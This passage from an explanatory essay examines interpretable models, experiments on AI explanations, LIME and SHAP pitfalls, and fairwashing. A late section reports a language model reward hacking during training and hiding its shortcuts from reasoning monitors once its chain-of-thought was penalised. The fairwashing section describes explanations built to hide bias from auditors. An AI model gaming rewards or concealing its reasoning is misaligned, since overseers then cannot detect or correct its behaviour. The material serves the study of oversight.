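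*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that recommends when to remove a kidney from the usual sequence of offers. The system estimates *p*, the probability that one of the first 100 patients on the list will accept the kidney, but does not choose who gets it. The paper assigns a penalty of 1 to leaving a hard-to-place kidney in sequence and 0.5 to needlessly removing one that was easy to place. The expected penalty is therefore 1 − *p* for keeping a kidney in sequence and 0.5*p* for removing it. These are equal when *p* is 2/3, so the system should remove kidneys with a lower *p*.

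The system uses two interpretable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules. Each gives a 99% confidence interval for its estimate of *p* and makes a recommendation only if the whole interval is on one side of 2/3. For donors with very poor overall scores and marked scarring of the kidney, the tree's interval runs from 3% to 7%, so it recommends going out of sequence. For another group, the interval runs from 49% to 71%, so the tree abstains. If only one model makes a recommendation, the system follows it. If both abstain or they disagree, the system refers the case to an expert.

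Pollack and colleagues tested the system on 21,574 kidneys that they had not used to build it. The rules settled 93.5% of cases, and the average cost was 0.143, which is 9.1% higher than XGBoost's 0.131. The extra cost was very uneven:

| Who made a recommendation | Share of kidneys | Cost with XGBoost | Cost with the rules | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, in agreement | 79.4% | 0.108 | 0.114 | 4.8% |
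| Only the decision tree | 7.8% | 0.224 | 0.287 | 28.0% |
| Only the rule set | 6.4% | 0.222 | 0.267 | 20.0% |

About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys on which only one model made a recommendation. These kidneys were often of middling quality and were hard for XGBoost too. If the system required both models to agree, it would settle 79.4% of cases, and the overall cost would be only 3.1% higher than XGBoost's. Both totals assume that XGBoost decides the deferred cases, but in practice human experts would, and they might do better or worse.

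The test also counts a prediction as correct if it matches what transplant teams did, and they may have been wrong. The rules were readable, so Pollack and colleagues could use an AI agent to compare 113 of them with the medical literature. The agent proposed reconsidering eight. Six of the eight would send kidneys out of sequence because of signs of recent injury, although newer studies suggest that such kidneys can do well. An opaque model that predicted those refusals perfectly would be scored as correct on all of them, even if they were mistakes. A later section discusses how to weigh lost accuracy against errors that people can find and correct.

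### When simplicity is unfair

A simpler rule can also change who gets chosen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, imagine a college that simplifies admissions by ignoring essays. Good writers from poorly funded schools lose a chance to show their ability. And if fewer students from those schools than from others write good essays, the college now has a reason to count their background against all of them.

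Here is an invented version with numbers. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and the college has 60 places. An applicant with a strong essay has a 0.9 chance of graduating and anyone else has a 0.5 chance, whichever group they belong to. In group A 80 applicants wrote a strong essay, but in group B only 40 did. A college that reads the essays learns nothing more about an applicant's chances from knowing the group. A college that ignores them sees only the group averages:

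- group A: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82
- group B: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66

It can now get more graduates by preferring group A, even over the 40 people in group B who have a 0.9 chance of graduating. The table compares four ways to fill the places.

| Rule | Expected graduates | Expected places for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery among everyone | 44.4 | 30 |
| Group A only | 49.2 | 0 |
| Lottery among strong essays | 54 | 20 |
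| Group B's strong essays, then a lottery among everyone else | 50 | 47.5 |

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that if a rule ignores group membership and lumps together people with different prospects, adding group membership makes it more accurate but admits fewer people from the disadvantaged group. The step from the first row of the table to the second is an example. They also prove that every simple rule has a more complex alternative that is at least as accurate and gives the disadvantaged group at least as large a share of places, however many places there are. For some number of places, the alternative does better on both. The last row of the table is such an alternative to the lottery.

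The third row is a reason for caution about this result, because reading the essays produces the most graduates but gives group B fewer places than the lottery did. The rule that produces more graduates than the lottery and also gives group B more places uses the essays and favours group B, which the law may forbid.

The proofs depend on several assumptions. Group membership must make no difference to a person's prospects once all the other facts are known. Group B's disadvantage must also hold at every level, meaning that the ratio of A to B rises as prospects improve. In the example, the ratio is 80 to 40 among strong writers and 20 to 60 among the rest. A lower average for group B is not enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case where B's average is lower but taking account of group membership helps B.

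"Simple" also has a narrow meaning here. A simple rule groups people by some of their features, ignores the rest, and gives everyone in a group that group's average score. Decision trees work this way, but weighted sums such as the loan formula do not, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to weighted sums. They also compare simple rules with people's true prospects, which a real opaque model can only estimate.

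A field experiment by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr, cited by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, provides some evidence of the effect outside mathematics. It studied American laws that stop employers from asking applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, perhaps because employers began using race to guess who had a record.

A more complex model is not necessarily fairer, however. In the heart study, the additive model detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's, and XGBoost had almost the same gap. Bin Tareaf and colleagues reduced the additive model's gap to about one percentage point by editing the model, but using different cut-offs for men and women worked about as well for either model. Removing sex as an input to the additive model left a gap of about four points, because other inputs partly acted as proxies for sex.

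### Small averages and single lives

How much harm is done by losing one percentage point of accuracy depends on what the model is used for. A lender that loses a point makes a little less money and refuses a few more good borrowers, who may find another lender. If a cancer test catches 91% of tumours instead of 92%, then among 10,000 people with cancer it misses another 100.

The kidney rules were right 80.2% of the time and XGBoost 81.5%. The test set included 2,738 kidneys that went unused despite acceptable quality scores. XGBoost would have flagged 2,079 of them for faster placement and the rules 1,920, a difference of 159. Someone still has to accept a flagged kidney in time for it to be transplanted, but if even one in ten of those 159 had reached a patient, about sixteen more people would have received a kidney.

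An average loss can also obscure who is affected. Eisenberg and colleagues report an average loss of 1.1 points over many datasets, from which a hospital can learn little about the loss on its own patients. In the heart study, the researchers decided beforehand to treat any difference below 0.005 as negligible. That is a reasonable convention for comparing models, but whether a loss is negligible depends on what happens to the people the model gets wrong.

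For most kidneys, the rules lose so little accuracy that using an opaque model would be hard to justify. The choice is harder for the one in five kidneys on which the two interpretable models disagree. The opaque model's better predictions could save the most kidneys in this group, but it was still wrong about a third of the time there, so a doctor would also have the most reason to ask why it made its recommendation.

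## Do explanations help people to make better decisions?

A doctor who asks why a system recommends sending a kidney out of sequence hopes the reasons will help her decide correctly whether to accept the advice. Researchers can test this by giving some people advice with an explanation and others the same kind of advice without one, then comparing how many correct decisions each group makes. On average, the explanations have made very little difference.

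### Relying too much and too little

Overreliance is following a system's advice when the advice is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, a researcher describes fact-checkers who could see how confident an AI system was about each statement. When it was very confident, they did worse than the system would have done alone, and they sometimes overrode it even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true.

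An explanation could reduce both underreliance and overreliance if it helped people tell right advice from wrong. But it might just make all advice more convincing, in which case people would reject less right advice but accept more wrong advice.

Suppose that a bank's loan officers say yes or no to each application after seeing a system's advice. Without explanations, they follow 70% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they follow 80% and 65%. There are only two possible answers, so an officer who rejects wrong advice is always correct. If the advice is right for 80 applications in 100, the number of correct decisions is:

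- without explanations: 0.7 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 66
- with explanations: 0.8 × 80 + 0.35 × 20 = 71

If the advice is right for only 50 in 100, the explanations do harm:

- without explanations: 0.7 × 50 + 0.5 × 50 = 60
- with explanations: 0.8 × 50 + 0.35 × 50 = 57.5

The officers respond to explanations the same way in both cases. With explanations, they make ten more correct decisions for every hundred pieces of right advice and fifteen fewer for every hundred pieces of wrong advice. The gains and losses balance when the advice is right 60% of the time.

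The officers' correct decisions rose from 66 to 71 because they deferred more often to a system that was usually right, not because they became better judges. If they had always deferred, they would have made 80 correct decisions. Without explanations, they were 20 percentage points more likely to follow right advice than wrong advice, but with explanations they were only 15 points more likely. A bank that looked only at the total might keep the explanations through a recession that made the system much less accurate. An explanation that led officers to follow more right advice and less wrong advice would help however accurate the system was.

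Seeing how a system works can also make people less willing to follow its advice. Brown, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a study at a large fashion company in which staff were more likely to accept advice from a model they could not interpret than from one they could.

### The average over many experiments

The largest summary of the evidence is Haag's (2026) meta-analysis of 33 studies, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. It expresses each result as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

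People who had both advice and an explanation did better than people who had no help, by 0.52 standard deviations, in comparisons involving about 4,600 people. This figure includes the benefit of the advice itself. To isolate the effect of the explanation, Haag compared explained advice with unexplained advice, using data from 7,706 people, and found a difference of 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the explanation adds about one correct decision in every hundred, and the advice and explanation together add about six.

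The true effect may be even smaller. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as not describing how the researchers assigned people to groups. In the comparison of explained with unexplained advice, the average effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is small enough to be chance. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The comparison with no help showed no such pattern, so weak methods seem to have exaggerated the value of explanations in particular.

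The type of explanation made no clear difference either. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples of similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could easily be due to chance. There is no sign that a counterfactual helps a loan officer to judge an application, though it may be what a refused applicant needs.

Most explanations in these experiments probably did little to help or harm decisions. The near-zero average does not seem to come from large benefits and harms cancelling out, because when Haag removed five unusual results, the average barely changed and most of the disagreement among the rest disappeared. However, the studies mostly used post-hoc explanations, so they provide little evidence about interpretable models such as the kidney rules. Haag also left out studies in which people saw explanations only after deciding, to learn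 for the next case.

### Screening health proposals

Most of these experiments used invented settings. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied a real selection process at MIT Solve, which funds social ventures and receives thousands of applications a year. In the study, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 health proposals should go on to the next round. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: no help, pass-or-fail recommendations from the language model GPT-4, and recommendations with written reasons.

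*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that evaluators who never saw the recommendations agreed with them 54% of the time. Agreement was 73% among those who saw them and 75% among those who also saw reasons. The reasons added little overall, but they had a large effect on one kind of decision.

MIT Solve's staff considered some of its criteria factual, such as whether a prototype existed, and others matters of judgement, such as whether a proposal was good enough to merit a reviewer's time. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal on a matter of judgement, only 24% of unaided evaluators would have rejected it. Seeing the recommendation alone raised that share by 20 percentage points, and seeing it with the reasons raised it by 32. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on factual grounds, or recommended passing a proposal, the reasons made no significant difference.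 The 72 experts in the study responded to the AI's advice much like the other evaluators, most of whom were students.

It is harder to say whether the extra rejections were mistakes, because there is no agreed fact about which proposals deserve a second look. Lane and colleagues compared the evaluators' choices with the ratings of independent judges. In the 2025 paper, evaluators who saw AI recommendations, with or without reasons, chose better than those who saw none, and the reasons brought no further improvement. In the earlier version, evaluators who saw recommendations without reasons did better than both other groups. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a newer version in which, again, only recommendations without reasons improved decisions, and the reasons led evaluators to reject more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. The results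 differ between versions on whether advice with reasons is better than no advice, but adding reasons to the advice did not improve the choices in any of them.

The effect on rejections is worrying because wrongful rejections are hard to notice. A judge in the next round can still turn down a weak proposal that gets through, but a good proposal that an evaluator rejects gets no further review. Its authors may never learn that a persuasive paragraph led to the rejection.

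### Persuasion, used cars and law-school questions

Three sets of experiments from 2026 tested explanations written by language models, and they reached different results.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 participants to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount, based on facts about that person. All of them saw an AI prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with none, but no style of explanation changed their accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because the explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. The extremely persuasive style seemed to put some people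 off, since participants followed the AI less with it than with the neutral style and took much longer to decide.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. A language model gave them a single verdict on each car, based on its photographs and written specifications, and was right 75% of the time. Adding an explanation raised the share of correct decisions by about 3 percentage points. As with the loan officers, the gain came from people following correct advice more often, and they did not get better at catching the AI's errors.

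Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs alone and one on the specifications alone. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the combined advice was right equally often whether these two verdicts agreed or not. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right, but people treated it as confirmation. When the verdicts agreed and the combined advice was wrong, people overrode it 25% of the time if they could see the agreement and 37.5% if they couldn't. Seeing the verdicts conflict made no difference.

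People who saw both the explanations and the separate verdicts had the highest accuracy, 66.9%, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only the combined advice. They would have scored 75% by always following the advice. The extra information made people 9.6 percentage points more likely to follow correct advice, but 8.4 points less likely to override wrong advice. If people kept responding this way, the extra information would lower their accuracy once the advice was right less than about 47% of the time.

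The result most favourable to explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten hard questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, and ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. One group of 20 saw only the answers. The other groups also saw ChatGPT-5's explanations, explanations by human experts, or the probability ChatGPT-5 gave each possible answer. The table compares their results with those of the used-car experiment.

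| Task and help | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars, no explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% | 62.4% |
| Used cars, AI explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% | 65.4% |
| LSAT, answers only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

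With ChatGPT-5's explanations, the students followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They also did better than ChatGPT-5, which scored 60%, so they can't have succeeded just by deferring to it. But they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

This study is small, with 20 people in each group and ten questions. Cohen and colleagues found no comparable benefit when they gave 100 other students visual puzzles, in which they had to choose the panel that completed a pattern of shapes. Students without help got 24.6% right. Those who saw an AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, and adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities made no significant difference.

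In a smaller study with similar puzzles, 27 students gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, but the explanation didn't improve it further (48.8%). Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

### What the reader can check

These differences may arise because explanations help when people can check them against other information. An LSAT question includes all the information needed to answer it, so a careful reader can find the flaw if ChatGPT-5 gives a bad argument for a wrong answer. The used-car explanations offered less to check. A reader told that a price is fair for the car's mileage can confirm the mileage, but can't judge the price without knowing what similar cars sell for. Mishra and colleagues likewise suggest that their explanations described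 how the AI reached its verdict without adding any evidence about the car.

The screening experiment also fits this account. An evaluator who reads that a proposal has no prototype can look for one in the application. Among evaluators who saw reasons, those who clicked around the page more were more likely to overrule a rejection on factual grounds. The reasons had the most influence on judgements such as whether a proposal was good enough, where evaluators had nothing comparable to look up.

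Checking an explanation also has to be easier than doing the task from scratch. A visual puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, but to check a written explanation, a reader has to picture the shapes it describes. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this may be why explanations didn't help with the puzzles, though they note that the two tasks also used different AI models and that the explanations may have differed in quality. It is harder to say why the experts' explanations of the LSAT questions helped much less than ChatGPT-5's, since readers could check them just as easily. How well an explanation is written, or how closely it fits the AI's answer, may matter as much as whether someone can check it.

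Warren and colleagues asked 208 people, who could open the documents an AI system had used, to judge the system's verdicts on factual claims. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source, whether or not the AI was right. Those who also had a written explanation used the documents less, although they went back to them when the explanation seemed weak. Relying on the explanation saves time when it is sound, but a reader who doesn't notice a weakness in it may never look at the evidence.

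In the earlier example, the lender recorded an applicant's debt as 15 thousand when she owed 10 thousand. If the system shows the loan officer that her debt counted heavily against her, and displays the recorded figure beside her latest bank statement, he can find the error in seconds. But he can only trust or ignore an explanation that reports that applicants with her profile often default. Checking helps only if the explanation is faithful, since he would be looking at the wrong figure if something other than debt had decided the score.

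Doctors may be better than students at spotting a bad medical reason. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which clinicians accepted an AI's findings about an image more readily than its overall conclusion, apparently because they preferred evidence they could weigh for themselves. They also cite a study of medical imaging in which more detailed output helped the less experienced most. But clinicians can readily accept a finding that is wrong. The experts in the screening experiment deferred to the AI's reasons about as much as everyone else, so expertise may not protect doctors from a persuasive explanation of a wrong diagnosis.

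### Learning when to trust a system

A typical experiment lasts a single session, and participants never find out which of their decisions were correct. A doctor who used the same system for a year might learn where it tends to go wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that such experiments therefore underestimate what people and AI can achieve together.

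In a reanalysis first posted in December 2025, they found that only ten of the 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis had given participants feedback, by telling them the correct answers as they went along. They compared the performance of people working with AI with that of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. This is a harder test than Haag's, which compared explained advice only with unexplained advice. When people had explanations but no feedback, the effect was −0.31, meaning that the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. When they had both, the effect was 0.30, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, which includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

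Feedback could plausibly make explanations more useful. For example, a loan officer could learn that the system's advice is often wrong when it relies heavily on income from seasonal work, but only if he knows both what the system relied on and how the loans turned out. There is little evidence that this happens. Only 24 of the 370 results in the reanalysis came from people who had both explanations and feedback. None of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right, and explanations still didn't improve accuracy, though 20 decisions may be too few to learn much.

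Feedback is also incomplete for many morally significant decisions. A lender learns whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. A loan officer could therefore learn to distrust bad arguments for approval while continuing to believe bad arguments for refusal. The screening experiment suggests that persuasive reasons have the most influence on refusals.

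### Explanations that reveal bias

These experiments count a decision as better if it is more accurate, but an explanation can also give someone a reason to reject accurate advice. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers, deciding on real loans of $10,000 with the help of an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised borrowers for being female or not white, participants were more likely to override its recommendations, even though following them would have maximised profit. The explanations gave participants information relevant to whether the decisions were fair, and they acted on it, although this would count as a failure if judged by profit alone.

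Participants were less keen to see the AI's explanations when what they learned could cost them money. When their bonuses depended on whether borrowers repaid, they asked for the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations. They did this less when Chan hid the borrowers' demographic details or presented the explanations as purely financial, which suggests they were avoiding finding out about discrimination rather than the effort of reading. A bank that offers explanations but pays its staff according to repayment may therefore find that staff seldom look at them.

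In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these would have complemented what they knew and made their decisions more accurate. People may therefore skip explanations that would help them, as well as ones that would trouble their conscience.

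## Can an explanation hide why a decision was made?

A loan officer can use an explanation to catch an error only if the explanation accurately describes how the system reached its decision, and a post-hoc explanation may not. It can be accurate for one applicant but not the next, and a lender that dislikes one explanation can often find another that fits the decision equally well.

### A straight line against a curve

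Suppose that the lender replaces its formula with an opaque model. Nobody can read the model, but for people who earn 40 thousand it happens to behave like this, with debt in thousands:

Score = 680 − 0.2 × debt²

Each extra thousand of debt now costs more than the one before. Our applicant owes 15, so she scores 680 − 45 = 635, and the lender refuses her as before. LIME can explain the refusal without access to the formula:

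1. It invents applicants who differ slightly from her, say with debts of 14 and 16.
2. It runs the opaque model on them and gets scores of 640.8 and 628.8.
3. It gives more weight to the invented applicants who are most like her.
4. It fits a simple model to the scores, usually a weighted sum.
5. It reports the simple model's weights.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

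Σ π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the opaque model, *z* is an invented applicant, π(*z*) is how close that applicant is to the real one, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. Mathematics doesn't settle how to measure closeness or complexity, so someone has to choose.

Here LIME estimates that each thousand of debt lowers our applicant's score by 6 points, which is nearly exact for small changes. She needs 15 more points to get the loan, so she might pay off 2.5 thousand. Her score would then be 648.75, just over a point too low.

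The same method works much worse for people further from the threshold. A man with the same income owes 30 thousand and scores 500. According to LIME, each thousand of debt lowers his score by 12 points, so he works out that he must pay off 12.5 thousand to reach 650. When he does and applies again, he scores only 618.75, because LIME approximates a curve with a straight line that is accurate only near his original debt.

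The two applicants would also be puzzled if they compared explanations. His explanation implies that the score starts at 860 and falls by 12 for each thousand owed. By that rule, she would have scored 680 and got the loan.

### Shapley values when inputs interact

SHAP divides the result among the inputs by averaging over the orders in which they could join. The order made no difference in the original loan formula, but it does when the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose that a model starts everyone at 695 and takes off 1 point per thousand of debt for people with permanent jobs, but 4 points for people with irregular work. An applicant with irregular work and a debt of 15 scores 635. Compare her with someone who has a permanent job and a debt of 10, and who scores 685. There are two ways to get from 685 to 635:

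- Changing the debt first costs 5 points, and changing the job then costs 45.
- Changing the job first costs 30 points, and changing the debt then costs 20.

Averaging gives debt a share of 12.5 points and the job 37.5, which correctly add up to 50. Without her extra debt, the applicant would score 655, enough for the loan. But if she reads that the debt lowered her score by 12.5 points, she may think that getting rid of it would bring her to only 647.5. The 12.5 is misleading because it is partly based on how much the debt would lower the score of someone with a permanent job.

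In practice, SHAP averages over many more inputs and comparisons, so this kind of mistake is harder to spot. Günther and colleagues cite a mathematical result that local attributions are informative only about models that are simple enough. The attribution doesn't show whether the model is simple enough.

### The case against post-hoc explanations

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that explaining a model with a simpler approximation does not guide action, reveal the real reasons for a decision, or provide grounds for blame. They imagine a law school that admits students by their college grades and LSAT scores. On invented data for 150 applicants, a neural network makes 6 mistakes and a straight-line rule makes 9. The school uses the network and explains its decisions with a straight line that approximates the network well for LSAT scores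 around 165. An applicant with a score of 175 would conclude from the line that a grade average of 3.0 is enough, when the network requires about 3.4.

LIME draws a new line for each applicant. Babic and Cohen argue that this makes things worse, because two rejected applicants may each get a line that would have admitted the other. They compare the method to a clerk explaining why a judge refused a prisoner parole. The clerk looks through that morning's cases, notices that everyone released had earned a high-school diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that he was refused for lacking one. The pattern is real, but the judge may never have thought about diplomas. If everyone released had worn a blue T-shirt, that would have fitted the decisions equally well. The prisoner may spend a year studying for nothing, and his lawyers may attack a policy that doesn't exist.

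Post-hoc explanations can also misdirect blame. Babic and Cohen describe a patient who ranks low for a kidney and receives a post-hoc explanation that cites gender. She may condemn the system as sexist even though gender didn't play that role in her ranking. The next section covers whether designers can use explanations to escape blame.

The argument is strong against presenting a local approximation as the rule, but it is weaker as a reason to think that different explanations must be insincere. The opaque lender penalises the man's next thousand of debt twice as heavily as the woman's, so the different figures it gives them are accurate. The applicants would be mistaken only if they applied those figures to large changes or to each other. The clerk's explanation is worse because it could be false even for the prisoner who receives it.

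The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued that people need a justification for a decision more than its actual cause. On her view, a bank may give any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as low income. Babic and Cohen respond with the example of two pilots flying one behind the other. If the leader slows down because of cloud but says the gap between the planes had grown too large, the follower will wrongly predict when he will slow down next time and may crash into him. They also imagine a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and cites their lack of remorse, a respectable reason that he never applies to white defendants, so each sentence looks justified until someone compares it with the others.

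Courts tolerate this risk partly because judges can't reliably report their own motives. Babic and Cohen think we can expect more of software, since an interpretable model shows what produced its output. *Justifiability and AI*, which they wrote with Savulescu three years later, is much closer to Hadfield's view. The pilots explain why that view is incomplete. A reason that only justifies a refusal may not help someone avoid the next one.

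### Choosing the explanation that looks best

An honest lender can mislead people by accident. A dishonest one can search for an explanation that hides what it is doing. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how to automate the search. Their program looks for short lists of rules that imitate an opaque model while appearing fairer than it. It scores each list by adding together:

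- how often the list disagrees with the model
- how unequally the list treats two groups
- how long the list is

The user decides how much weight each of these gets. Unfairness here means the difference between the groups' rates of favourable outcomes.

One experiment used census data about 32,561 Americans and an opaque model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. A program searched for short lists of rules that would match the model's predictions but appear fairer. Among the people whose outcomes the program had to explain, the model's rate of favourable predictions differed between men and women by 13 percentage points. The best list agreed with the model on 90.8% of people, but its gap was 5.8 points. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important input to the model and the least important input to the list. A company could show an auditor that list as a summary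 of its model and so understate the gap between men and women.

A high rate of agreement with a model doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because a stand-in can agree with a biased model on nearly all decisions and still look much fairer. Suppose a lender approves 30 of 100 men and 17 of 100 women. A set of rules that copies these decisions but approves 7 more women agrees with the lender 96.5% of the time and shrinks the gap from 13 points to 6. All 7 disagreements involve women the lender refused, so the rules are wrong about some of the people with most reason to complain.

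Explaining one decision at a time gives even more freedom to hide the reason for it. Aïvodji and colleagues took 2,634 women for whom the model had made an unfavourable prediction. Among the people similar to each woman in the data, the model treated men and women unequally. For every woman, the program found rules that gave the same unfavourable result but treated the men and women in that group equally.

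The deception worked less well on data about reoffending in Florida, where the best rules agreed with the model on only 74.8% of people. An auditor who could compare the rules with the model would notice the disagreement, but a company does not have to allow the comparison. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that deceptive explanations could also rationalise decisions about new people and could carry over to other opaque models. They concluded that the deception would be difficult to detect in practice.

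A lender can take advantage of this freedom without running a program like this. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for a bug, from adversarial ones, such as a refused applicant who suspects discrimination. The developer wants the most revealing explanation. The lender knows that the applicant may use whatever it tells her against it, and it can choose from many methods and settings, with no single correct explanation to check its choice against. With SHAP, for example, the choice of whom to compare her with can determine whether her income seems to count for or against her.

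Bordt and colleagues doubt that testing the explanations would solve this. An examiner with little access to the system can check only that an explanation is consistent with the decision. One with enough access to check more could test the decisions directly and would hardly need the explanations. This seems right for discrimination, which shows up in patterns of decisions. But a loan applicant who wants to know how much debt to pay off still needs an explanation, and the lender may have little reason to mislead her about that.

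### Explanations that nobody can use

An explanation can also hide the reasons for a decision if its intended reader can't understand it. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, studied this in two experiments with 194 graduate students on a software course, most of whom had some experience in industry or research. Each spent about eight hours writing explanations for an imaginary low-cost device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The device grades a photograph of the eye from 0 to 4. The students had to explain both the system in general and individual results.

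In the first experiment, 124 students received one of six versions of a policy on explanations. Some versions were one sentence long, while others listed detailed requirements. The versions also gave different purposes or none. These differences had little effect on what the students wrote. Many students said they had complied when they clearly had not.

In the second experiment, 70 students received the detailed policy, learned that the explanations were for nurses and patients, and lost marks if they didn't comply. Compliance rose on almost every requirement, but only 20% reported which personal data the system used and 47.1% gave a way to report misuse or harm. The explanations were still mostly useless to patients. The researchers judged that 87.7% of the individual explanations in the first experiment and 85.7% in the second required expertise in machine learning. Nearly half of the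 individual explanations highlighted parts of the eye with no description of what the highlighting meant. One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a string of numbers.

Enforcement clearly reduced only one kind of failure. More explanations, especially the general ones for nurses, now described how the device fitted into patient care, perhaps because students were marked on requirements that made them think about harm and how to report it. The few good handouts told patients what the result meant and what to do next, such as seeing a specialist urgently.

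The researchers judged the explanations themselves, without testing them on nurses or patients. The students had no medical colleagues to ask, so a company making a real device might do better. But the students knew how to run LIME and SHAP, and under stricter rules they included more items without making their explanations much easier to understand.

### When a model learns to leave things out

Language models can give reasons for their answers in text that anyone can read, but the text may leave out what caused the answer. A training accident at Google shows how training pressure on the text can make this worse.

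Developers train these models partly by grading their answers and rewarding high grades. A model can sometimes earn a high grade through a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes the tests without doing the job. This is called reward hacking. Developers often look for it in the model's written reasoning, where the model may describe the shortcut openly. In one small training run, which did not produce a released model, a penalty meant for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

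Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that during training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its actual solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

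Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts. The drop also comes from one small run, and the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

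In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues against this kind of training. He says developers should train only on a model's final output, because they need its reasoning to detect misbehavior. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic broke this rule by mistake more than once ("CoT" is chain-of-thought). Redwood Research warns that later models could partly inherit the habit of hiding their thinking if developers use the affected models to start their training.

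Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess loan applications, and in its reasoning, the model sometimes treats an applicant's postcode as a sign of bad risk. If the lender trains the model by penalising any mention of postcodes, the mentions will probably stop. But the model may go on using postcodes, and the lender will have lost its easiest way of finding out. It would be safer to change the applicant's postcode, see whether the recommendation changes, and penalise any such change.

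In the experiments Peters describes, people who had stated a reason tended to act on it afterwards. In Google's run, by contrast, the model's stated reasons became more acceptable but its conduct did not. A rule that requires an automated system only to give acceptable reasons may therefore produce such reasons without improving the system's decisions.

### Simpler models or clearer limits

One reply is to use an interpretable model instead of approximating an opaque one. The applicant can then see the rule that decided her case, and the lender can't present a more flattering one instead. Babic and Cohen imagine a law school that admits anyone for whom LSAT ÷ 100 + grade average ÷ 2 is more than 3.5. An applicant with an LSAT score of 170 can work out that she needs a grade average above 3.6. Babic and Cohen do not want to require such models everywhere, because some are less accurate and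 because a rule with 10,000 inputs would be useless for planning. They tentatively favour banning opaque models where democratic freedoms or fair procedure are at stake.

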